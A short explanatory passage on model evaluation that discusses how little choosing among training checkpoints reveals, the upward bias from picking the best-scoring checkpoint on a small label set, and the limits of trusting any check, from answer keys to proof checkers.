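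Such choices reveal very little about individual answers. Picking one of 16 checkpoints conveys at most four bits of information. But when accuracy rises during training and then collapses, that can be enough to select an improved model from before the collapse.

Even 50 labels would help a developer decide when to stop training, but the final test would need new labels. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all 60% accurate, and their scores on 50 questions vary independently. By chance, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 13 points too high on average.

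### Where checking ends

Each of these checks relies on something that nobody has fully checked. An answer key depends on the people who wrote it, and a proof checker depends on its own code and the computer that runs it. Anyone who tests these things eventually has to trust their own eyesight and reasoning, which is the problem of the criterion again. Someone might conclude that trusting a model's votes is no worse than trusting an expert.

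A check can be fallible and still be useful, but it needs a good chance of being right when the model is wrong. A calculator and an expert with pencil and paper can both make mistakes, but they are unlikely to both get the same wrong answer.
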